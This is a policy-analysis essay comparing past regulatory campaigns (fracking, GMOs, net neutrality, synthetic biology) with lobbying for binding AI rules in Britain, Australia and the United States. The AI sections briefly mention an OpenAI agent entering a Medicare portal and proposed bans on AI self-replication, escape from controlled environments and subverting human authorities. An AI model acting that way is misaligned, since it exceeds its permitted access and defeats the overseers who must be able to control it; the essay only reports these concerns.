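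The campaigners were also lucky to face a weak industry. The Conversation's *Fracking resolution in New York* points out that gas prices had fallen, that New York had less shale to exploit than its neighbours and that the industry had never been a major part of the state's economy. The state's highest court had also upheld the right of towns to ban fracking. Cuomo had reason to worry about the left of his party, since Zephyr Teachout, who opposed fracking, had just won a third of the vote against him in the Democratic primary (Waging Nonviolence's *Environmental movement scores huge victory with New York fracking ban* (2014)). All this made a ban less politically risky for him. It explains less well why he chose a total ban over the pilot projects, and the coalition's refusal to compromise probably mattered in that choice.

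### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

A 1990 directive banned the sale of genetically modified organisms in the European Union without approval. If national governments disagreed about an application, the European Commission made a proposal and the governments voted on it by qualified majority, which gave larger countries more votes. Greenpeace and other groups could therefore lobby each national government. A run of food scares had already made the public nervous. In France, Greenpeace and another group had obtained an injunction against growing a modified maize from the Swiss company Novartis, according to *Towards Meaningful Moratorium on GMO*.

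At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, France asked for a formal moratorium. Britain objected that this would be illegal, and Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, notes that the ministers' legal service agreed. After 20 hours of negotiation the ministers rejected the French request, The Independent reported. Five governments (France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg) then declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Seven others declared that they would authorise nothing until someone had shown that it did no harm. Both declarations appear in *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), from Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's European committee. Twelve of the fifteen member states had thus backed some form of suspension. The German minister,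 Jürgen Trittin, called it a "de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (quoted in Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999)).

So no legal instrument backed the moratorium, only the governments' votes, and it also depended on the Commission's willingness to tolerate it. When ministers deadlocked, the 1990 directive required the Commission to adopt the proposal itself, as it had done in January 1997 for the maize that Greenpeace later challenged in France. In 1999 the Commission protested that it had "a clear legal obligation" to process the dozen or more pending applications, BioWorld reported, but it did not force them through.

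This willingness ended once the EU had adopted its labelling and tracing rules in 2003. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved a sweetcorn made by the Swiss company Syngenta, for food but not for growing. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* reports that it was the first new approval since 1998. Ministers had again failed to reach a qualified majority either way, so the decision passed to the Commission (Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004)). Similar deadlocks had kept products out for five years.

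The biotech companies had powerful allies abroad. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers export modified crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had denied (WTO, 2006). The panel also held that the moratorium had unduly delayed approvals, but it had ended three years earlier.

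Approvals did not bring the products into European shops, however. Syngenta decided not to market its sweetcorn in the EU (Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all*). In June 2005 ministers reached a qualified majority against the Commission for the first time on this subject and rejected all eight of its proposals to lift national bans (Times Higher Education's *GMOs*, 2005). The EU told the WTO (2010) that it had authorised 34 modified organisms since 2003, while the Americans still complained about delays. The moratorium lasted about five years, and the labelling rules that the five governments had demanded stayed in force after it ended.

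### Net neutrality in the United States

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing any of it or charging for faster delivery. In January 2014 a federal court struck down net neutrality rules made by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency with five members. Campaign groups such as Free Press wanted the FCC to make new rules by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, which would let it regulate providers much like telephone companies under Title II of the Communications Act. Tom Wheeler, the FCC's chairman, reportedly preferred a complicated "hybrid" plan. Public-interest groups thought this plan would leave ordinary users unprotected against their own providers, according to The Nation's *Obama Tells FCC Implement Strongest Possible Rules Protect Net Neutrality*.

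President Obama could not order Wheeler to change his mind. On 10 November 2014 he publicly asked the FCC to use Title II, citing almost four million public comments, while accepting that "ultimately this decision is theirs alone" (The White House, *Statement by the President on Net Neutrality*, 2014). Wheeler replied that the FCC was an independent agency and would add the president's submission to its record (FCC, 2014). In February 2015 it voted three to two for Title II. Wheeler may already have been moving that way, and nobody can be sure how much the statement changed. But the campaigners had gained the support of Obama, who had no formal vote, and his statement gave Wheeler political cover for the stronger option.

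The rules took effect in June 2015 and lasted three years. After Trump took office, a new majority at the FCC voted in December 2017 to repeal them. In April 2024, with a Democratic majority again, the agency voted three to two to bring them back, and industry groups sued (TV Technology's *U.S. Appeals Court Strikes Down FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*). The groups included CTIA, the wireless companies' trade association. A federal appeals court halted the new rules ten days before most of them were due to take effect, and on 2 January 2025 three judges unanimously set them aside, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

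The judges relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended Chevron deference. In 2016 another appeals court had upheld the Title II classification because the statute was ambiguous and the FCC's reading was reasonable. In 2025 the judges interpreted the statute themselves and decided that broadband was an "information service", which the FCC cannot regulate under Title II. The industry therefore won much more than it did in 2017, because a repeal lasts only until the FCC's majority changes. After this ruling, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband service unless Congress acts (Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025)). State laws survived, including California's of 2018 (Cambridge's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality*).

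American agencies are also less independent than they were in 2014. In February 2025 Trump ordered them to send significant draft regulations to the White House for review. This makes the president a more useful target for campaigners if he agrees with their demand, and a much bigger obstacle if he doesn't.

### The failed call for a moratorium on synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new genetic sequences and organisms. In May 2010 the American J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had made a bacterium controlled by a genome built in the laboratory. Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the implications. That December the commission recommended caution and continued oversight, but saw no reason for a moratorium.

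Three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, the International Center for Technology Assessment and ETC Group, led the criticism. They argued that the commission had called for caution without putting any actual restrictions in place. An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, partly supports them, suggesting that deliberate releases of synthetic microbes would be good candidates for at least a temporary bar. In March 2012 the groups published a set of principles that included a moratorium on releasing synthetic organisms or using them commercially until governments had developed proper regulations and biosafety measures and had examined the alternatives (Friends of the Earth's *New declaration calls for precautionary oversight for synthetic biology* (2012)).

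According to the Wilson Center's *Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, 113 organisations backed the declaration, but they addressed it to government officials in general. No single American official could have granted the demand. The bioethics commission could only advise, and the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration shared the power over products, with gaps in what they covered. In 2013 a start-up took orders for the seeds of a genetically engineered glowing plant without needing a permit, because the Department of Agriculture's rules applied to possible plant pests, which did not include this plant. The biotech industry, which was developing fuels and chemicals with engineered microbes, opposed a moratorium, and the United States never imposed one.

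A more focused campaign might also have lost. The groups could describe plausible accidents, but they could not point to anyone as directly affected as a Pennsylvania family with a gas well beside its house.

### Why AI is a harder case

Companies needed approval to drill in New York or sell genetically modified crops in Europe, so officials could block them by withholding it, without first writing a new rule and defending it in court. Delay helped the campaigners because companies couldn't drill or sell while the argument went on. The FCC had no permit to withhold, so it had to write rules, and these lasted the shortest time of the three successes. Three cases are a very small sample, but they agree with the earlier point about licensing.

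A company needs no permit to train a frontier model, so delay helps the developer. In November 2026, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" whether people could keep control of advanced AI, a view not so different from Zucker's on fracking. Zucker's uncertainty kept drillers out, but AISI's has no legal effect on anyone. Campaigners might therefore do better to ask first for a requirement that developers get permission, even a narrow one, than for an immediate pause. Some will look to approvals that developers already need, such as planning permission for data centres, but a planning authority assesses the building rather than the model.

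Campaigners can't be sure that an official review will help them. New York's review gave Cuomo a reason to act, and he had promised beforehand to be "bound by what the experts say", as Transport Topics' *Cuomo to Ban Fracking; Health Officials Call It Unsafe* reports. In Europe, research suggesting that modified crops might endanger a butterfly led the Commission to put new applications on hold shortly before the ministers met, according to The Independent. But the review of synthetic biology went against the campaigners, and the FCC acted without a scientific review. A group that asks for a review should care a great deal about who conducts it and whether companies will have to show that their product is safe.

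AI campaigners also have more trouble pointing to visible harm. Fracking threatened people's drinking water, modified crops were going into their food, and anyone could understand how losing net neutrality might slow a video. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a real event to cite, but the victim was a technology company and few members of the public are likely to have noticed. The worst harm that PauseAI and ControlAI fear has not happened, and they cannot wait for it before campaigning. Data centres are visible and local, and voters dislike them, but an official could satisfy those voters by moving the building elsewhere.

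AI companies also matter more to the governments that would have to restrain them. Cuomo could give up shale gas at little cost to his state's economy, and the gas stayed in the ground. An AI developer that one country turns away may be able to train its model in another and sell access over the internet. Europe could at least stop modified maize at the border, though it still had to defend its restrictions at the WTO. A national leader may reasonably ask what a ban would achieve if other countries did not join it, which is one reason some AI campaigners also lobby foreign ministries for a treaty, as the campaign against landmines did.

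## Lobbying ministers in Britain and Australia

British campaigners who want binding AI rules have to win over ministers. The most systematic attempt comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence and has lobbied in Britain since November 2024. Human rights groups have separately pressed for a broader AI law. By 4 December 2026 neither ControlAI nor these groups had won a binding rule, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham had begun to warn publicly that people could lose control of AI.

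### How ControlAI recruited its supporters

ControlAI's staff approach legislators they have never met. When one agrees to meet, they explain the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction and then ask the legislator to sign a public statement. They encourage those who sign to speak out and to act in Parliament through debates, amendments and bills.

The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes it fairly easy to sign. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain can manage the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation". The promise was in Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Because the statement doesn't mention a ban, a signature is poor evidence that a politician would vote for one.

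By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who acknowledge a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. They calculate that the roughly three people who did the British parliamentary work, starting with no contacts, each recruited about 31 politicians a year. Of the eight other British campaigns they compared with ControlAI, only two recruited at a similar speed, and both had far more resources. These were the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which wanted a climate law.

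The total of 125 signatories overstates ControlAI's support at Westminster. Thirty-two of them sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and have no vote in the UK Parliament. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs had signed. The Big Ask, a climate campaign, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, though that was a lighter commitment. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began. By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had run for about as long, but ministers had announced no AI bill.

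Face-to-face briefings seem to have worked better than mass emails. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with five to ten signatures. This fits evidence from American rulemaking that officials take little notice of identical comments.

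### Why it started with legislators

Lobbying backbenchers can help a campaign aimed at the prime minister. ControlAI was unknown in 2024, and a prime minister's office has little reason to listen to an unknown group with no visible support. MPs are much easier to meet. They can also question ministers, amend government bills and summon witnesses to committees, and a prime minister needs his own MPs to pass laws and keep his job.

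The change of prime minister in July 2026 showed another advantage of winning support from MPs and peers. ControlAI had briefed Keir Starmer's office by early May, but any goodwill it won there may have left with his advisers. The MPs and peers who had signed were still in Parliament. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, later introduced ControlAI's bill. He also sits on the Liaison Committee, and its *Oral evidence* (2026) lists him among the members present when Burnham made his most important announcement on AI.

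ControlAI also lobbied the executive directly. With help from parliamentary lawyers, it drafted a bill to regulate frontier AI and presented it to the prime minister's office. In a policy brief, ControlAI proposes a regulator that would license frontier developers and prohibit specific dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised self-replication, escape from a controlled environment and autonomous self-improvement. Licensing would give British officials the power over AI developers that New York's environment department had over drillers. Ministers did not take up the draft, and ControlAI has invited any willing MP to introduce it instead.

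The group was competing with an industry that had hundreds of documented meetings with ministers. Some people also held positions in both the public sector and the industry. Matt Clifford was to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the government what conflict-of-interest assessment had been carried out beforehand.

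### Adding a shutdown power to a government bill

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Westminster Brief recorded an exchange that month in which a peer cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. The minister answered that existing regulators would deal with AI, using AISI's findings.

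Two months later, with ControlAI's help, Sobel drafted an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let the secretary of state order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers had not asked for this power. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored the amendment.

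The cyber bill was a better vehicle than a backbench bill because ministers wanted it to pass. The kill-switch proposal would also have created an enabling law, so campaigners in a later crisis could have lobbied one minister to use it. But the government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such a power can work only with international agreement. Without it, a minister in London could switch off a British data centre while the same model kept running in Virginia.

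### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that someone could use to build it.

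The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it was able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. This definition avoids the argument over how many domains an AI must master, which is a persistent problem for the American bill. But nobody could safely prove that a system met the definition, because proving it would mean letting the system cause the harm that the bill is meant to prevent. A regulator would have to infer the ability from tests of skills such as hacking and deception. In practice, the restrictions on precursors would probably matter more than the ban, and they would depend heavily on what the government chose to call a precursor.

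On 9 September, the same week the bill arrived, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The same day Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. He wanted development to be regulated, which was different from what Sobel wanted.

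ControlAI published the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers on 11 September. Stan notes that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The letter was much harder to sign than the campaign statement because it committed signatories to a specific ban.

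The government refused to support the bill. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His reply did not rule out legislation, but it made no commitment that campaigners could hold him to.

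The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. On the Fridays that the Commons sets aside for backbench bills, MPs who won a place in an annual ballot go first, so a Ten Minute Rule bill often gets no debate, and a single MP can then block it by shouting "Object". Even a successful second reading would only have sent the bill to a committee. Lawyers writing for Mondaq had expected it to make little progress without government backing. No ban became law that day, and Burnham's announcement seventeen days later did not propose one.

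He was much more receptive to the letter's other request. On 22 September he promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He mentioned a meeting that King Charles had convened the week before, so the letter may have had little to do with his promise. A diplomatic initiative was also easier for him than a ban, because it required no vote in Parliament and imposed nothing on companies.

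### The human rights groups

Groups concerned with discrimination and privacy worked through Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its September report called for an AI law based on equality, data protection and the right to an effective remedy. The government is expected to reply to committee reports, normally within two months, which gives campaigners a useful deadline. The reply to this report was due by 14 November, but ministers missed that deadline.

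Three days later representatives of ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the law reform charity JUSTICE, wrote to Burnham. The letter appeared on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories asked for an AI bill that would put mandatory obligations on everyone from developers to users, prohibit AI that is incompatible with human rights, and set up an independent regulator with enough money and power to do its job. They also wanted Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and they opposed any exemptions that would weaken these protections.

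Ratification is the demand that ministers could most easily meet. Britain signed the convention in 2024, and ministers can ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects within 21 sitting days. But a treaty alone does not create duties that a British court can enforce against a company, so ministers would still need domestic law. The government itself causes some of the harms that the letter's signatories complain of, such as those from AI in welfare and asylum decisions. Ministers could instruct their departments to change how they use these tools, without waiting for a bill.

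The letter and ControlAI's programme both call for an independent regulator and for duties during development. The letter does not mention superintelligence, and ControlAI's statement does not mention discrimination, so a minister can more easily satisfy one camp while giving the other nothing. The letter predates Burnham's announcement of 30 November, which did little to address its concerns. His four principles did not mention discrimination or redress for people whom an AI system has treated unfairly.

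### What changed Burnham's public position

Burnham had shown little interest in AI before he took office. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe reported that Burnham and his team did not see it as a priority in itself. A week after becoming prime minister, he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. He gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes his later admission that he "had to be persuaded" to do it and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

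On Friday 27 November attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took services offline as a precaution, but regular payments continued. By Monday the government had found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Nobody had identified them. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

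The attack differed from the problem in ControlAI's briefings. People had apparently used AI as a tool for an ordinary crime or act of sabotage, and no system had escaped from its developer. Better security at the DWP might have stopped the attack, but a ban on superintelligence probably would not have. It still gave Burnham a British example of harm from AI, in a department that millions of people depend on. The Hugging Face break-in in July had been less directly connected to Britain.

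On the Saturday, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. AISI's directors wrote to him on the Sunday, and the government published their assessment the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors told him AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know whether this would lead to recursive self-improvement without human involvement. The Straits Times quotes their view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

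According to the account of the letter in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, signs of recursive self-improvement may only become available once it has begun. This is the directors' best argument for acting early, because if they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The letter was more cautious than some coverage suggested. Several news reports attributed to AISI the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter.

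Burnham told the committee that his intervention had been prompted by AISI, talks with other leaders and the companies themselves, some of which had said governments needed to step in. He did not mention ControlAI in that explanation, though its campaign may still have influenced him. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the DWP attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

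### What he announced on 30 November

Burnham set out four guardrails, which he hopes other governments will adopt. People must be able to control AI systems, notice when one is going wrong and intervene. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies. AI should benefit the public, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

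The guardrails came with a package of domestic measures.

| Measure | What the government will do | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee | Burnham will chair ministers' discussions of AI | None directly, though it could agree on a bill |
| Independent evaluation | AISI will offer to help test companies' models | Voluntary |
| International standards | AISI will publish proposals before the G20 meeting in Miami | None unless a government writes them into law |
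| New money | The Budget adds £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defence | None |
| Reviews after the DWP attack | Officials will examine the attack and every department's defences | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers will complete its passage through Parliament | Binding once in force, on companies that fall within its scope |

The cyber bill is the only item that could bind a developer, and ministers had introduced it long before the attack. The Prime Minister's Office announced one new amendment to the bill. It would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services, but would add no duty for AI companies.

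That evening No 10 published a two-page letter from Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*. MPs can use it to hold him to what he has said, but a developer that ignores it breaks no law. A prime minister cannot make law without Parliament's authority, which is also why James I could not ban starch-making by proclamation.

Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed those in the business committee's report, published a fortnight earlier. Burnham did adopt the report's aims, but not the statutory powers that the committee had found missing. AISI is unusually well funded, with about eight times the annual budget of its American equivalent, according to an Associated Press (2026) estimate. But its money and expertise don't give it access to a company that declines to cooperate. Byrne pressed this point at the hearing, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside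 evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Some people in the industry were ready to go further. Amodei had published principles for AI legislation that same month, including audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would answer the usual objection that most frontier developers are American, since Britain can set terms for anyone who sells to British customers. It would still need a statute, and a company might leave a market of Britain's size rather than comply.

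### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has compared the plan with the G20's work after the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. The G20 cannot make law, so the compact's legal force would have to come from elsewhere. For example, the tougher capital rules for banks that G20 leaders endorsed in November 2010 took effect in Britain in January 2014 through European legislation.

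A compact would therefore not bind anyone in Britain until ministers used an existing power or Parliament passed a new law. Campaigners could reasonably ask why Burnham does not prepare that bill during the talks. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would immediately apply to at least one frontier developer. Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait for the summit. His best argument for delay is that a law passed now might differ from whatever the G20 agrees, but Parliament could amend it.

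President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the compact will need American and Chinese approval if it is to cover the whole G20. enikos.gr reported that by 4 December few people knew what form the compact would take. Burnham was likely to begin private talks rather than make any substantive move when he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami later that month. One senior figure close to the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", the phrase the 70 parliamentarians had used in September. Such a coalition could go ahead without the United States, but most of the companies it wanted to restrain would be outside its members' territory.

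### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australian ministers came closer to a binding rule than British ministers did, but then dropped it. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required companies to test their systems, keep records, allow human oversight and let people challenge decisions. The guardrails would also have covered general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Husic asked the public whether he should amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a new AI Act. All three options needed legislation, so he was offering to sponsor a bill rather than claiming he already had the power to impose the guardrails.

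Campaigners wanted Husic to go through with the mandatory guardrails. Australians for AI Safety, a group of researchers and advocates, called for an AI Act that included them and for an independent AI safety institute. But after the May 2025 election, Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and regulators and left the guardrails out. A week earlier it had announced an AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding.

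The campaigners therefore got the institute without the law, which is roughly where Britain has been since 2023. An institute is cheap and companies seldom oppose one, so it is convenient for a minister to offer. Husic's proposal was also very easy to drop because nothing had yet become law. His successor did not need a vote in Parliament or a formal repeal, and AI companies had carried on as usual in the 15 months since he proposed it.

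The guardrails might have covered cases like the disclosed entry of an OpenAI agent into a Medicare portal. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that held the data to report a serious data breach, and for a government portal that would be a public agency, not the AI developer. The country's main computer-crime offences depend largely on what a person knew and intended, and a developer could say it never meant its agent to enter the portal. Husic's guardrails might not have stopped the agent, but they would have required its developer to test the system and keep records, which would at least have given a regulator a starting point for an investigation.

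## Lobbying the White House

American campaigners can ask a president for things no British minister could grant alone, because Congress has already passed laws that apply to AI developers in some respects. Joe Biden used one to make developers report on their largest models. Donald Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements, but in June 2026 his Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

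### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Campaigners had asked him for different things. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had published a list of possible executive actions that April. Civil rights groups wanted him to give force to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles his science office issued in 2022. People worried about losing control of AI had attracted attention with two open letters in the spring, one of which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

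The people who helped draft the order probably had more influence than any of the letters. That December, Politico reported that they included staff at RAND, a research institute that has long advised the US military. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The leading AI companies had little reason to oppose a duty to report test results, since seven of them had promised in July to test their models before release.

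In the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Biden invoked the Defense Production Act and told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

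Commerce began with a survey in early 2024. On 11 September it published a proposed rule that would have required companies to report each quarter whether they were carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. They took public comments for a month but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

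Developers therefore had to do little in those 15 months. The largest ones had to answer the Commerce Department's questions, but they did not have to pass a test, delay a release or publish anything. Few models were large enough to reach the reporting threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, at about a fifth of it, though companies preparing larger training runs had to report their plans. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

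Some later coverage has blurred the difference between Biden's order and Trump's. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes Biden's push for safety as voluntary too. That was true of the companies' promises in July 2023, but his order made the reports compulsory. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) more accurately contrasts Biden's mandate with the voluntary framework that followed.

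The voluntary arrangements lasted longer than the compulsory one. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier developers. But Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a number of companies were still sharing models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that now does this testing. Trump had no reason to cancel arrangements the companies had accepted. A final reporting rule would have been somewhat harder to remove than an executive order, although the Republicans who took over Congress in January 2025 could have overturned it by a simple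 majority.

### An order against state laws

A president needs much less legal power to discourage regulation than to impose it. He can withdraw his predecessor's orders, sue states over their laws and attach conditions to federal grants. Opponents of AI regulation therefore have at least as much reason to lobby the White House as its supporters do.

After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to object, and the leaders gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband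 money.

A draft of the order leaked in November, giving campaigners about three weeks to fight it. Consumer, child-safety and civil liberties groups opposed it, as did some prominent Trump supporters, including his former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. They failed to stop it but may have won a concession. Both the draft and the signed order directed officials to write a federal law that would override state AI laws, but only the signed order called for it to exempt some of them, including those that protect children.

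The order did not repeal any state law, since only Congress or a court can override one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. But a threat from the White House can change what legislators do, even when it has no legal force and no court has ruled against the state. Trump had criticised Colorado's AI Act in the order, and Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law five months later, though its legislators had already been trying to revise it. Utah's frontier AI bill failed after a single hostile letter from the White House.

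### Conservative campaigners ask for mandatory tests

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only the US government and a small group of companies and banks access to Mythos, a new model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House then blocked the company from giving Mythos to more organisations. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. Officials also began drafting an executive order on testing.

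Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, tried to shape the order by praising the president. On 11 May, ARI (2026) wrote to commend his reported plan to screen frontier models before release. It urged him to replace voluntary, developer-led oversight with a more structured system.

A week later, more than 60 of Trump's political allies made a stronger demand. In a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, they called for mandatory testing and "government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems before they are deployed", as Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports. (MAGA, or "Make America Great Again", is Trump's movement.) The signatories pointed out that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump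 to test most powerful AI models*. They also attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public.

Bannon signed the letter, as did Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement who chairs Humans First. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists a signatory from outside the populist right, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. Campaigners worried about loss of control had found allies who were more often worried about jobs, and whom Trump could not easily dismiss as Democrats.

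These allies were still asking for more than most of the president's advisers would accept. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Axios found that even officials who supported testing had retreated from the idea that the government should approve models.

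The draft order that reached Trump's desk would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Reporters disagree about whether this was compulsory. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* says the draft "would have required" access, whereas Kahn describes a voluntary system. Kahn is probably right, because WIRED also reports that officials changed little except the length of the review, and the version Trump signed was voluntary.

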